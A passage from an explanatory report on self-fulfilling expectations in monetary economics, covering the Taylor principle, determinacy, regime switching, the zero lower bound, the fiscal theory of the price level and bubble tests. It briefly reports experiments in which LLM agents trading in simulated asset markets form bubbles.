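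Models that converged on the fundamental value in markets with only their own copies did not stay there in markets with other models. Saxena and colleagues ran a market of six different models 50 times. Only two of the models formed bubbles on their own, but bubbles appeared in 52% of the runs. In other markets, they placed one Gemini-3-Flash agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B. It first forecast 60, then switched to predicting the others' forecasts because it was losing money. It earned about 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents and a maximum of 1,300, and the bubbles became sharper than in markets with only Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini also stopped forecasting 60 when placed among the Qwen agents, but it followed the trend more cautiously, earned 320 points and slowed the bubbles.

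Both models were trying to forecast accurately, as instructed. Gemini-3-Flash's forecast of 60 was right among copies of itself because the other five also forecast 60. The same forecast was badly wrong among trend-followers, so rewarding accuracy favored abandoning it.

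## Changing the feedback so that one stable forecast remains: the Taylor principle

So far, the number a, which measures how strongly an expectation moves the outcome, has been fixed in each market. For inflation, a central bank can change a by choosing how its interest rate responds to inflation. Under the Taylor principle, the bank raises its rate by more than one percentage point for each percentage point rise in inflation. In theory, the main purpose of this rule is to leave only one stable forecast.

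The Taylor principle is named after John Taylor, whose 1977 model with many stable price processes appeared earlier in this report. In 1993 he described American policy with a rule in which the interest rate rose by 1.5 points for each point of inflation. As Vansteenberghe (2026) notes in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, Taylor chose 1.5 as a convenient round number rather than estimating it.

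### A slope above one

Davig and Leeper (2007), in *Generalizing the Taylor Principle*, use a model with only two equations. From here on, π stands for inflation, i for the interest rate, and both measure deviations from their normal levels. If the real interest rate is constant, the equations are

i(t) = E[π(t+1)]

i(t) = φ·π(t) + v(t)

The first is the Fisher equation. Lenders want compensation for expected inflation, so the interest rate moves with it point for point. The second is the bank's rule, with a slope of φ and a policy shock v, which is any departure from the rule. Together they give

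π(t) = (1/φ)·(E[π(t+1)] − v(t))

This is the equation from the beginning of the report, with a = 1/φ and −v/φ as the fundamental. A slope φ of 1.5 makes a about 0.67, while a slope of 0.8 makes a equal to 1.25, the value at which a coin toss could affect the outcome forever.

Suppose inflation is one point above normal for no reason. With a slope of 1.5, people must expect it to be 1.5 points above normal next quarter, then 2.25, and about 58 after ten quarters. In the only bounded solution, inflation depends on just the policy shock, v. If nobody can predict v, inflation equals −v/1.5, so a surprise tightening of one point lowers it by 0.67 points. If half of each shock carries over to the next quarter, inflation equals −v/(1.5 − 0.5), so the same tightening lowers it by one point.

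With a slope of 0.8, the unexplained point of inflation fades by a fifth each quarter, as it did when a was 1.25. Inflation can therefore follow

π(t+1) = 0.8·π(t) + v(t) + e(t+1)

where e is again unpredictable noise. At a slope of exactly 1, people expect inflation to stay wherever it is, so any constant level is self-consistent and the bank needs a slope above 1.

With a slope of 0.8, a forecaster whom everyone believes can again make any first announcement and be right every quarter. With a slope of 1.5, a first announcement of 8 produces inflation of 5.3 today. For inflation to reach 8 next quarter, the forecaster must then announce 12, followed by 18 and 27. Only a forecast of zero is both accurate and bounded. The higher slope limits how much a forecast can move the inflation it predicts. It also makes the fundamental solution E-stable, because each revision removes a third of the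 remaining error.

However, the bank has only made the other self-consistent forecasts explosive. Excluding them still requires the usual assumption that rules out explosive paths, which is harder to justify for inflation than for share prices. Oddly, the bank prevents arbitrary inflation by threatening to make it worse. When inflation is one point above target, the bank raises its rate by 1.5 points, and since the real rate cannot change in this model, expected inflation has to rise to 1.5 points above target. John Cochrane objects, as Vansteenberghe recounts, that uniqueness depends entirely on what the bank would do on paths that never occur, which also makes it hard to estimate whether the Federal Reserve has followed the principle.

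### Sticky prices and the long run

A central bank normally hopes to lower inflation by raising the real interest rate, which reduces spending. The standard New Keynesian model includes this channel by assuming that firms change their prices only now and then. Its equations, without shocks, are

x(t) = E[x(t+1)] − σ·(i(t) − E[π(t+1)])

π(t) = β·E[π(t+1)] + κ·x(t)

i(t) = φπ·π(t) + φx·x(t)

Here x is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. σ measures how strongly spending responds to the real interest rate. β is the weight firms give to the next quarter, usually about 0.99, and κ measures how much a higher output gap raises inflation. The bank responds to inflation with strength φπ and to the output gap with strength φx, neither of them negative. The model has one stable solution exactly when

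κ(φπ − 1) + (1 − β)φx > 0

If the bank ignores output, a single stable forecast again requires φπ above 1. Inflation and output can both jump, so the model needs two explosive roots. With β = 0.99, κ = 0.3, σ = 1 and no response to output, φπ = 1.5 gives two complex roots with a size of 1.21. Lowering φπ to 0.8 gives roots of 1.448 and 0.865. The smaller root is below 1, which allows a sunspot whose effect fades by about 13.5% a quarter.

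The inequality describes the bank's long-run response to inflation. Suppose inflation were permanently one point higher. By the second equation, the output gap would be permanently higher by (1 − β)/κ, or 0.033% with these numbers. The bank would raise its rate by φπ + φx(1 − β)/κ in total, and the inequality requires this total to exceed one point. Responding to output adds very little to the total. A bank with φπ = 0.8 would need φx above 6, which means raising its rate by more than six points whenever output was 1% above normal.

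Since the long run is what counts, the first move can be small. Return to the Fisher equation and suppose the bank sets

i(t) = 0.8·i(t−1) + 0.3·π(t)

The central bank raises the rate by only 0.3 points in the first quarter, but if inflation stays a point higher, the rate eventually rises by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 points. The model has one explosive root, 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, for its one jump variable, so it is determinate. Bhattarai, Lee and Park (2013), in *Price Indexation, Habit Formation, and the Generalized Taylor Principle*, prove that in a much richer model with sticky prices, a long-run response above one is necessary for determinacy, and sufficient under mild extra restrictions. A bank can therefore satisfy the principle even if its short-term rate lags behind inflation for a few quarters. Galí (2026), in *Rethinking Monetary Policy Rules*, argues that the short-term nominal rate is a poor guide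 to policy, and that a rule for the long-term real rate would be more useful.

The threshold of one does not always apply, even for a fixed rule. *Revisiting the determinacy on New Keynesian Models* (2017) includes a variant in which the inequality above is neither sufficient nor necessary. The threshold can also depend on average inflation. Vansteenberghe cites a 2011 calculation by Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko for a bank that responds only to current inflation. If inflation averages 6%, that bank has to raise its rate by almost ten points for each extra point of inflation to keep the solution unique.

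### Responding to forecasts

Interest rates affect prices with a delay, so it seems sensible for a bank to respond to the inflation it expects and not to the inflation it already has. This change can undo the design. With only the Fisher equation and a rule of slope φ, the results are:

| Inflation the bank responds to | φ = 1.5 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| This quarter's | One stable solution | Many |
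| Next quarter's, as people now expect it | Many | Many |
| Last quarter's | None | Many |

If the bank responds to expected inflation, the rate must equal both E[π(t+1)] and φ·E[π(t+1)]. Expected inflation must therefore be zero, but neither equation includes today's inflation, which can jump with a new coin toss every quarter as long as nobody can predict the toss. If the bank responds to last quarter's inflation, the roots are plus and minus the square root of φ. When φ is 1.5, both roots are explosive and there is only one jump variable, so no stable solution exists unless inflation starts at exactly zero. When φ is 0.8, neither root is explosive. An earlier paper by Meyer-Gohde finds that purely forward-looking and purely backward-looking rules fail in the same way in a broad class of models where output returns to normal in the long run.

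Sticky prices leave some room for a forecast-based rule. Let the bank set i(t) = φ·E[π(t+1)] in the New Keynesian model, and look for solutions in which people expect inflation and output to be λ times their current values. The equations then require

βλ² − (1 + β − κσ(φ − 1))·λ + 1 = 0

Both values of λ must be larger than 1 in absolute value, or a sunspot can fade and survive. One value reaches 1 when φ falls to 1, which gives the usual lower limit. The other danger is a value of −1. Putting λ = −1 into the equation gives κσ(φ − 1) = 2(1 + β), so φ also has an upper limit of

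1 + 2(1 + β)/(κσ)

With β = 0.99, κ = 0.3 and σ = 1, the limit is about 14.3, and no central bank responds that strongly. But the limit falls sharply as prices become more flexible. It is 2.3 if κ is 3, and it falls to 1 as prices become fully flexible, so no suitable slope remains, which is the result in the table.

With a slope of 20, which is above the limit, the bank's overreaction can make an arbitrary belief about inflation come true. One value of λ is about −0.29. Suppose that for no good reason people expect inflation to be 0.29 points below normal next quarter. The bank cuts its rate by 5.8 points, which raises output to 4.3% above normal and today's inflation to one point above normal. Next quarter, people expect inflation to be slightly above normal in the quarter after, so the bank raises its rate sharply and inflation falls to 0.29 points below normal, as they had expected. The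 swings get smaller each time, so a ban on explosive paths does not exclude them.

Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, studied a central bank that guides policy by private forecasts, either from professional forecasters or implicit in asset prices. Rules that respond to such forecasts are particularly prone to multiple equilibria. If the bank instead tries to hold the forecasts exactly at its target, typically no equilibrium exists.

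Suppose the bank can learn about a shock only from private forecasts. If everyone trusts the bank to offset the shock, the forecasts stay at 2% and the bank learns nothing. So it doesn't change its rate, inflation departs from 2%, and the forecasts turn out to be wrong. But if the forecasts move, the bank has missed its target of keeping them at 2%. Bernanke and Woodford conclude that the bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy, though private forecasts may still contain useful information.

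McCallum was less worried about strong responses to forecasts. If demand in the model above is subject to an unpredictable shock, the MSV solution makes output equal to the shock and inflation equal to κ times the shock. People always expect inflation to return to normal next quarter, so the bank never has to act and the size of φ doesn't affect the outcome, which is the same for a slope of 20 as for a slope of 2. McCallum adds that a very large slope amounts to setting the interest rate so that expected inflation equals the target, which other economists had recommended as good policy. He does require φ to be above 1 and treats smaller values as inadmissible.

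His reply is correct if people settle on the MSV solution, but a bank cannot assume they will. Evans and McGough (2003), in *Monetary Policy, Indeterminacy and Learning*, searched numerically over many policy rules and three calibrations of a similar model. Every type of rule that responds to forecasts had sunspots that people could learn for some parameter values. Some of those values were unreasonable, but others closely matched calibrations that economists use. Adding a response to current output or to last quarter's interest rate did not always prevent the problem. As in their work on simpler models, people could learn these sunspots only when they used the common factor form of the forecasting rule.

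### When the rule itself may change

A bank's slope can change with its governor or during a financial crisis, and people who know this will take it into account. Davig and Leeper let policy switch at random between two regimes with slopes φ₁ and φ₂. The probabilities of staying in each regime for another quarter are p₁₁ and p₂₂. For the Fisher equation, they find one stable solution if at least one slope is above 1, each slope is above its own regime's staying probability, and

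(1 − φ₂)p₁₁ + (1 − φ₁)p₂₂ + φ₁φ₂ > 1

They call the inequality the long-run Taylor principle. Suppose the active regime has a slope of 1.5 and lasts 20 quarters on average. The minimum slope in the weaker regime then depends on how long that regime lasts:

| Average length of the weaker regime | Minimum slope in that regime |
|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.09 |
| 2 quarters | 0.55 |
| 5 quarters | 0.82 |
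| 20 quarters | 0.95 |

A bank can therefore almost ignore inflation for a quarter during a crisis, or respond slightly too weakly for years. An arbitrary belief may fade while policy is weak, but it will grow without limit once the active regime returns, and people know this. Even when the solution is unique, weak policy amplifies shocks to the real interest rate. If these shocks are unpredictable, inflation moves by 1/φ times the shock, so with a slope of φ = 0.8 it moves 25% more than the shock.

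Davig and Leeper extended the method to the New Keynesian model, but they considered only solutions that depend on the current regime and shocks. Roger Farmer, Daniel Waggoner and Tao Zha found a sunspot solution that this restriction excludes, using slopes of 3 and 0.92 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.95 of staying in the respective regimes. Barthélemy and Marx (2019) explain in *Monetary policy switching and indeterminacy* that the sunspot operates only in the weaker regime and vanishes when the active regime begins, so the solution depends on past regimes.

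The Fisher equation gives the intuition, although its own conditions exclude this case because 0.92 is below 0.95. While the weaker regime lasts, the sunspot's effect is multiplied each quarter by 0.92/0.95, or 0.968. Like the fragile share bubble, the effect has to be larger when it survives to make up for the chance that it won't, but the factor is still below one, so the effect shrinks instead of exploding.

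Barthélemy and Marx then derived conditions that cover all bounded solutions. Satisfying the Taylor principle in each regime separately is neither necessary nor sufficient for a unique bounded solution. One regime can violate the principle if the other responds strongly enough, but not too strongly. These cases are rarer than Davig and Leeper's method implies, and a large violation may allow multiple bounded solutions.

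Switching between two regimes can allow sunspots even if both satisfy the principle, provided their slopes are very different. In the stricter regime, the bank fights expected inflation with a deep recession. Expected inflation moves away from normal, but expected output moves back towards it for a while. In the milder regime, a large expected output gap can keep expected inflation from moving away. If either regime lasted for ever, any arbitrary belief would eventually explode, but switching between them can repeatedly push the belief back before that happens. Foerster (2013), in *Monetary Policy Regime Switches and Macroeconomic Dynamics*, also finds that an active regime can be too aggressive, but that switching between inflation targets does not affect determinacy.

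People's beliefs about the next governor's rule are also part of the feedback, so it is not enough for each governor to have a sound rule.

### Whether a response to output can help

Under the New Keynesian inequality, a central bank can compensate for a weak response to inflation with a strong response to output. With φπ at 0.8 and φx at 7, the solution is unique. This works only because permanently higher inflation raises output permanently in that model, by 0.033% per percentage point. In other words, the model's long-run Phillips curve, which relates inflation to output, is not vertical. Many economists doubt that a central bank can permanently raise output even a little through higher inflation.

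Meyer-Gohde and Tzaawa-Krenzler (2025), in *Informational Inertia and the Taylor Principle*, show what happens without that link. One of their examples is an equation from Robert Lucas, in which output departs from normal only when inflation surprises people:

x(t) = α·(π(t) − E₋₁[π(t)])

where E₋₁ again marks what people expected a quarter earlier, and α is a positive number. Nobody can expect to be surprised, so the expected output gap is always zero. Put that expectation into the demand equation and the bank's rule, and all the output terms disappear, leaving

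φπ·E₋₁[π(t)] = E₋₁[π(t+1)]

Whatever the size of φx, expected inflation explodes from any level except zero if φπ is above 1, and fades if φπ is below 1. The bank with φπ = 0.8 and φx = 7 now faces many stable solutions.

Meyer-Gohde and Tzaawa-Krenzler prove the same result for models in which firms update their information only occasionally, or see the economy through noisy signals. In all of these models the long-run Phillips curve is vertical, and the bank must respond to current inflation by more than one for one. A response to output or to forecasts cannot replace this. The condition is stricter than in the sticky-price model but easier to apply, because a bank does not need to know β, κ or σ to check it. They also find that with a vertical long-run curve the original principle is robust without adding the real interest rate to the bank's rule, which some economists have proposed so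 that the real rate cancels out of the Fisher equation in any model.

These results are for a rule whose slope does not change. When policy switches between regimes in the model, the limits are again tighter than under sticky prices.

### Responding strongly only to arbitrary inflation

A central bank may have good reasons to tolerate some inflation, such as that caused by a temporary rise in oil prices. Nakamura, Riblier and Steinsson (2025), in *Beyond the Taylor Rule*, argue that it can do so without allowing sunspot forecasts if it commits to respond strongly to inflation that fundamentals do not explain.

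In the Fisher model, suppose the bank is willing to accept one point of extra inflation after an oil shock, then half a point, then a quarter. Call this intended path π*. The bank sets

i(t) = E[π*(t+1)] + 1.5·(π(t) − π*(t))

Any gap between actual and intended inflation would grow by 50% a quarter, so the intended path is the only bounded one. Along that path, the interest rate rises by only half a point when inflation rises by one, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the bank had broken the Taylor principle.

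Telling the two kinds of inflation apart is harder. The bank must know how much of a rise comes from oil and how much from people expecting a rise, and the public must believe that it knows. Nakamura and colleagues think economists worry too much about self-fulfilling inflation, because the result is fragile when people are not fully rational. They worry more about a bank losing its reputation for fighting inflation, and conclude that only banks with high credibility can safely ignore an inflationary shock. The commitment also requires the bank to be able to set whatever rate its formula gives, which it may not be able to do when that rate is well below zero.

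## Checking for other solutions far from the steady state

The Blanchard–Kahn count relies on a straight-line approximation near one steady state, but a central bank's rule cannot be a straight line everywhere. People can always hold cash, which pays no interest, so they will not lend at a rate much below zero. With this floor in the model, a rule with a slope of 1.5 still passes the count, but there is a second steady state and infinitely many paths that lead to it.

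### A slide from 1.9% to −2%

Suppose the real interest rate is always 2% and the bank's inflation target is also 2%, so the nominal rate is normally 4%. In this section, inflation and interest rates are ordinary percentages and no longer deviations. The bank sets

i(t) = 4 + 1.5·(π(t) − 2), or zero if that is negative

and the Fisher equation requires expected inflation to equal i(t) − 2. Without shocks, people foresee the path, so next year's inflation is 2 + 1.5·(π(t) − 2), but never less than −2. Inflation of 2% repeats itself for ever. So does inflation of −2%, with an interest rate of zero and a real return of 2% that comes entirely from falling prices.

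| Year | Inflation, starting from 1.9% | Interest rate | Inflation, starting from 2.1% | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 3.85 | 2.10 | 4.15 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 3.24 | 2.51 | 4.76 |
| 8 | −0.56 | 0.16 | 4.56 | 7.84 |
| 9 | −1.84 | 0 | 5.84 | 9.77 |
| 10 | −2 | 0 | 7.77 | 12.65 |
| 16 | −2 | 0 | 67.7 | 102.5 |

Every path that starts below the 2% target, including the one from 1.9%, is self-consistent in every year and never explodes. A ban on explosive paths therefore excludes only the paths that start above the target.

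At 2% inflation, there is one explosive root, 1.5, and one jump variable, so a solver would report a unique solution. At −2%, where the rule is flat, the root is zero, so there are many stable solutions. Inflation there can respond to a new coin toss every year, as long as it averages −2% and stays below about −0.67%, where the bank's rate reaches zero.

Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (1999), in *The Perils of Taylor Rules*, showed that the existence of the second steady state does not depend on these particular numbers. On a graph with inflation on the horizontal axis, the bank's rule is a curve, and the real rate plus inflation is a straight line. They cross at the target, where the curve is steeper, so the curve lies below the line just to the left of the target. Further left, the line falls below zero but the curve cannot, so the two must cross again. This holds even if the rule has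 jumps, unless the bank at some point raises its rate as inflation falls. It also holds if the floor is slightly negative. With a floor of −0.5%, the second steady state in the example moves to −2.5%.

Sticky prices do not remove the problem. In simulations of a sticky-price model, Benhabib and colleagues found paths from the neighbourhood of the target to the low-inflation steady state for a wide range of parameter values. On some of these paths, inflation first fluctuates around the target for a long time. An economist with data from that period could estimate a slope above one and conclude that the economy was stable. Arifovic, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2018) point out in *Learning to Live in a Liquidity Trap* that the low-inflation steady state can also involve low output.

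Benhabib and colleagues concluded that central banks that respond strongly to inflation near the target are more likely to cause a deflationary slide than those that fix an interest rate or exchange rate. This conclusion is stronger than their mathematics supports, because they proved that such slides are self-consistent but did not calculate how likely people are to come to expect one.

### Why explosive inflation may break no condition

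The usual argument discards the paths that start above 2% because they explode. *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules* (Cochrane, 2011) argues that economics gives no grounds for discarding them. On the path that starts at 2.1%, inflation is about 5.8 percentage points above target after ten years. But output, consumption and the real interest rate in this model are the same every year as they would be with inflation at 2%.

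The transversality condition does not help, because it restricts people's real wealth, not nominal prices. Cochrane checks this for government debt, the one asset in his model whose real value could depend on inflation. Suppose the government always sets taxes, net of its spending, to cover the real interest on its debt. The real value of the debt then stays constant on every inflation path, so no household accumulates wealth that it never spends.

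At an inflation rate of 2.1%, supply equals demand in every market, so no market pressure pushes inflation back to 2%. The Taylor principle only ensures that inflation will rise further. A share bubble is different because its holders would own more and more real wealth. Also, when a share sells for less than its dividends are worth, buyers push its price up.

Central bankers usually say that the principle lowers inflation by reducing spending, which is correct in models where people look only at the past. In one such model, with a spending response of 1 and a κ of 0.3, a slope of 1.5 gives a root of 0.85, so excess inflation shrinks by 15% a period. A slope of 0.8 gives a root of 1.06, so excess inflation grows by 6% a period. That model has only one solution, and the principle makes it stable. In the forward-looking model, the principle makes every solution but one unstable, so the central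 bankers' explanation does not support the way economists use the principle there.

Michael Woodford defended the standard choice by arguing that inflation can leave the target only if people first expect it to end up much further away, and that such expectations would not arise easily. Cochrane replies that a small surprise could change long-run expectations a great deal, because everyone in his model knows that the central bank will respond to 2.1% inflation in a way that produces more inflation. He compares this to seeing a waiter trip and immediately expecting the whole stack of plates to crash. Woodford's argument is also weaker below the target, where people need only expect mild deflation.

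### Whether people could learn an explosive path

In *Inflation Determination with Taylor Rules*, McCallum (2008) accepts that no condition on real variables excludes explosive inflation. He excludes it because people could not learn to forecast it. When the slope is above one, the fundamental solution is E-stable but the explosive one is not.

Cochrane (2009), in *Can Learnability Save New-Keynesian Models?*, objects that McCallum's learners can see the bank's policy shocks, which real people cannot. If half of each shock carries over to the next period, the interest rate in the fundamental solution moves by half a point for each point of inflation, whether the bank's slope is 1.5 or 3. People therefore cannot learn the slope from the data, and without it they cannot know that inflation of 2.1% would lead to an explosion. But on an explosive path, they can soon infer the slope from the growth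 of inflation, so Cochrane concludes that the explosive solutions are the learnable ones.

In reply, *Determinacy, Learnability, Plausibility, and the Role of Money in New Keynesian Models* (McCallum, 2012) distinguishes forecasting from understanding. People can learn, without knowing why, that half of any deviation usually remains a period later, and this is enough for them to forecast.

Evans and McGough (2018), in *Equilibrium Selection, Observability and Backward-stable Solutions*, settle much of the technical dispute in McCallum's favour. They prove that people can learn the fundamental solution whether or not they observe the shocks, even if their forecasting rule includes more past inflation rates than it needs. The explosive solution is fragile because, when the shocks are hidden, people can learn it if their rule uses exactly two past inflation rates but not if it uses three or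 more.

Learning also supplies the pressure toward 2% inflation that Cochrane could not find. People first forecast inflation from past data, and their spending then determines today's price. If they forecast 2.1% for next year, inflation this year is only 2.07%, because that is enough to make the bank set the 4.1% interest rate that the forecast requires. They see that inflation is lower than they had forecast, and they keep revising the forecast down until it reaches 2%, without the bank having to make any threat.

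This is the most convincing reply for paths that start slightly above the target, but it replaces rational expectations with a particular assumption about how people revise their beliefs. In the laboratory share market described earlier, groups extrapolated trends and produced bubbles even though the fundamental price was E-stable. However, the pull towards that price was much weaker there than it is here.

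Evans and McGough's proof also uses a linear approximation around the target, so it does not cover the floor. In the flexible-price example, a forecast of −1.9% produces inflation of −0.6%, and repeated revisions lead back to 2%, which suggests people would not settle at −2%. But if they forecast −2.1%, the interest rate would have to be −0.1%, which is below the floor. No inflation rate then clears the market, and this simple account of learning no longer works.

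### Promises to change policy

Governments have ended hyperinflations by fixing their currency to gold or to a foreign currency. Several economists have proposed that a promise to do this could prevent one from starting. Cochrane answers that stopping an inflation is different from excluding the path that leads to it.

Suppose the bank promises to freeze the price level as soon as inflation passes 50%. On the path that starts at 2.1%, this happens in year 16, when inflation is 67.7%. People then expect no inflation the following year, so the interest rate in year 16 must be 2%. If the bank abandons its old rule and lets the rate fall to 2%, everyone's forecasts come true in every year, including the forecast of a sudden stop, so the path is still self-consistent even though the inflation ends sooner.

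To exclude the path, the bank would also have to keep the old rule, which requires a rate of 102.5% in year 16. No market can clear at both 2% and 102.5%, so nobody could rationally expect to reach that year, and reasoning backward rules out the path from year 0. This works in theory only because the bank promises two incompatible policies, which Cochrane describes as a threat to "blow up the economy". According to Cochrane, Andrew Atkeson, V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe designed their version so that markets clear in every period after the switch, but it still needs one period of incompatible policies. It's hard to see why anyone would believe such a promise when the bank could end the inflation instead.

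Cochrane does find one commitment that would work without contradiction, which is a government promise to return prices to their original level if inflation ever became extreme. Shortly before the government acted, people would expect prices to collapse, so cash would offer an enormous return. Nobody would lend at any interest rate the central bank could set, so the inflationary path could not reach that point. Britain returned to gold at the old price after wartime suspensions, but few people today expect a government to reverse years of inflation.

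To rule out slides towards deflation, Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe later proposed that the government promise to cut taxes if inflation falls too low, by enough to make its real debt explode. Households would then hold ever more wealth without spending it, which violates the transversality condition and so rules out this path. Cochrane accepts that such a policy is feasible. People who expected the tax cuts would feel richer and spend more at once, which would raise inflation before the slide began. But they would have to believe that the government would let its debt explode, and the promise does not rule out paths with inflation above the target.

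### A small guarantee for money

In 1983, Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff proposed a more modest promise, that the government will buy back money for a small quantity of goods. In their model, the money supply is fixed and people hold money because it makes purchases easier. A speculative hyperinflation can occur if everyone expects money to become worthless, but the government's promise can exclude it. Obstfeld and Rogoff explain this again in *Revisiting speculative hyperinflations in monetary models* (2021).

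Suppose a dollar normally buys one unit of goods and the government guarantees that it will always buy at least a hundredth of a unit. Prices can then rise at most a hundredfold. Near that limit, the fixed money supply would buy very few goods. People would hold so little purchasing power only if they expected money to lose still more value, which the guarantee prevents. They would instead try to hold more money, which would push prices down. Prices therefore cannot reach the limit. The same reasoning rules out each earlier step, so the inflation cannot start. Even a tiny or uncertain guarantee is enough to rule it out.

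Cochrane objected that everybody might sell all their money to the government at the limit and barter from then on. Obstfeld and Rogoff replied that the guarantee would still hold the next day, so anyone who had kept a dollar could still trade it. Cochrane's outcome requires assuming that money is useless to one person when nobody else holds any. Even then, a government could keep money in use by demanding it for taxes. Obstfeld and Rogoff's reply is persuasive for their model.

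The argument transfers less easily to a bank that sets interest rates, because it normally supplies as much money as people want. If the bank lets the money supply grow once prices reach the limit, people can rebuild their money holdings at that price level and the hyperinflation can end smoothly. The guarantee then stops the hyperinflation but doesn't prevent it from starting, just as a switch to gold would. The guarantee also has no effect on the slide to −2%, where money gains value every year. Obstfeld and Rogoff themselves say that several stable equilibria probably remain in any reasonable monetary model.

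### Letting taxes determine the price level

Cochrane's own solution is the fiscal theory of the price level. The condition it relies on resembles the pricing equation for a share:

government debt in dollars / price level = present value of future budget surpluses

The surpluses exclude interest payments and are measured in goods. Under the standard assumption, the government adjusts taxes to make this equation hold at any price level, so the equation does not determine the price level. Economists call such a policy Ricardian. If the government instead chooses its surpluses without regard to prices, only one price level satisfies the equation.

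For example, suppose the debt is 100 dollars and the expected surpluses are worth 100 units of goods, so the price level is 1. At a price level of 0.9, the debt would be worth 111 units, more than the surpluses backing it. Bondholders would feel richer and try to spend more, which would push prices back up to 1. The bank can hold the interest rate at 4%, which makes expected inflation 2%. Any unexpected inflation comes from news about surpluses. If their present value falls by 1%, prices rise by about 1% at once. A coin toss cannot move prices unless people think it will change taxes or spending.

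The fiscal theory excludes the unwanted paths with a condition on real wealth, which the Taylor principle lacks. This requires a strong assumption, that people believe their government would not raise taxes after a fall in prices made its debt more expensive. Cochrane concedes that data on debt, taxes and prices cannot distinguish the two regimes, because when inflation and taxes move together, taxes may have responded to prices or prices to expected taxes. The fiscal theory also works badly with a slope above one, because a central bank that follows the Taylor principle would generally magnify every fiscal surprise into explosive inflation.

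### Forgetting, and shocks with a final date

Angeletos and Lian (2023), in *Determinacy without the Taylor Principle*, keep Ricardian taxes and show that small frictions in memory and in coordination over time can leave only one equilibrium. It is the same equilibrium that the Taylor principle selects, but it no longer depends on that principle, so the central bank can choose how strongly the interest rate responds to inflation purely to stabilize the economy.

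The coin toss from the first section shows why forgetting could matter. A toss affects today's outcome only because people expect it to affect later ones. If everyone knows that nobody will remember the toss after ten periods, people in the tenth period have no reason to respond to it. People in the ninth then have no reason either, and so on back to the present, so the toss has no effect today. This argument holds only if past outcomes don't remind people of the toss, since its effect could otherwise persist through them.

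In lecture slides on the paper, *Determinacy without the Taylor Principle*, Bassetto (2024) calls the result a victory for the minimal state variable solution. He also identifies a weakness in both the Taylor principle and the fiscal theory, which is that they depend on what people expect policymakers to do in the distant future. People may neither understand nor believe those distant policies. Imperfect memory avoids that dependence, but it is less clear that forgetting would remove a second steady state, because people who remember nothing can still expect inflation of −2% every year.

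Ma and Roulleau-Pasdeloup (2026), in *A Step Towards a Solution to the Confidence-Driven Liquidity Trap Morass*, get a unique solution by limiting how long a shock can last. In the standard version of their model, a fall in demand continues each period with a fixed probability, so it has no final date. If that probability is low, there is one solution of the minimal type they consider. If it is high and the shock is small, there are two, and in one of them pessimism alone keeps the interest rate at its floor. If it is high and the shock is large, there is no such solution.

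They then assume that everyone knows a date by which the shock must have ended, although it may end sooner. Solving backwards from that date gives exactly one path, whatever the size of the shock. The assumption also removes a contradiction in advice to governments. In the standard version, public spending while the interest rate is at its floor raises private consumption in the first case but lowers it when pessimism is the cause. With a final date, it raises consumption, provided the interest rate can stay at the floor for long enough.

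Ma and Roulleau-Pasdeloup's solution is unique only once they specify which steady state the economy reaches after the shock. They find one path back to the target and one to the low-inflation steady state. Similarly, in the inflation example, if everyone knew that inflation would be 2% in year 20, it would have to be 2% in year 19, and so on back to today, but only because the year-20 rate was assumed. In Ma and Roulleau-Pasdeloup's solution, the effect of a persistent shock may also grow without limit as the final date moves further away. Woodford and Xie limit how far ahead people plan instead of how long the shock lasts, and they exclude the highly persistent shocks that cause this problem.

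### Volatility that a strong rule does not remove

Some self-fulfilling outcomes never move permanently away from the target. In the sticky-price model of Benhabib and colleagues, some paths settle into a permanent cycle around the target, even though the central bank raises its interest rate more than one-for-one with inflation near the target.

Risk can sustain another kind of fluctuation, which a linear model cannot represent at all. Suppose prices are fixed and the bank raises its rate by 1.5 points for each 1% that output exceeds normal. People save more when the future is more uncertain, so output follows

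x(t) = E[x(t+1)] − (1.5/γ)·x(t) − (γ/2)·V(t)

where x is the output gap as a fraction, γ measures how much people dislike risk, and V is the variance of next period's output. A linear approximation drops V. With γ = 10, the root is then 1.15, so any arbitrary slump would have to grow and the solution appears to be unique.

With V included, uncertainty about future output can sustain a slump. If output is 1% below normal and people believe next period's output has a standard deviation of 1.7%, they save just enough extra to keep output 1% below normal. They expect the same gap next period, so the expected path does not explode. Doubling the bank's response raises the required standard deviation to 2.4%, which makes the belief more extreme but does not exclude it.

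The belief has to meet demanding conditions: the uncertainty must be real, shrink as output recovers, and vanish when output is normal, since a variance cannot be negative. A bank that could measure V could offset it directly by cutting its rate whenever uncertainty rose. Responding more strongly to output alone would not have the same effect.

### A checklist for a model that passes the count

1. **Find every steady state.** Use the original equations with all their limits, such as the floor on interest rates, because the linear version usually has only one steady state. Set each variable equal to its own future value and solve from many different starting guesses. Then count roots at each steady state separately.
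2. **Follow paths well away from each one.** Start the jump variables at a range of values on both sides and run the original equations forward until the path settles, cycles, explodes or breaks a limit. Where risk matters, repeat this with the variance terms included.
3. **Write down what excludes each unwanted path.** A violated transversality condition or budget constraint is a reason within the model. If the reason is a promise about policy, check that markets could clear while the government kept it, and that people would believe it. If the reason is learning, state the forecasting rule and where people's beliefs start. When the only reason left is that a path moves away from the preferred steady state, record it as an assumption.

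## Testing data for bubbles and sunspots

Theory does not exclude every arbitrary forecast, so whether actual prices have ever followed one has to be tested with data. A tester can observe prices, dividends and interest rates, but not what people expected or knew at the time. As Hamilton and Whiteman (1985) explain in *The observable implications of self-fulfilling expectations*, a fundamental that traders see and the analyst doesn't can therefore produce the same data as a bubble.

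### A dividend increase that only traders foresaw

The share pays 5 a year and is worth 100. Suppose traders learn in year 0 that the dividend will rise permanently to 5.8145 from year 11. In year 10 the share will be worth 5.8145/0.05 = 116.29. Discounting back at 5% interest gives a price of 110 in year 0, 110.50 in year 1 and 111.03 in year 2, the same prices as in the steady bubble in the first section. An analyst with data up to year 10 would see a constant dividend and a rising price, and could easily conclude that the share was in a bubble.

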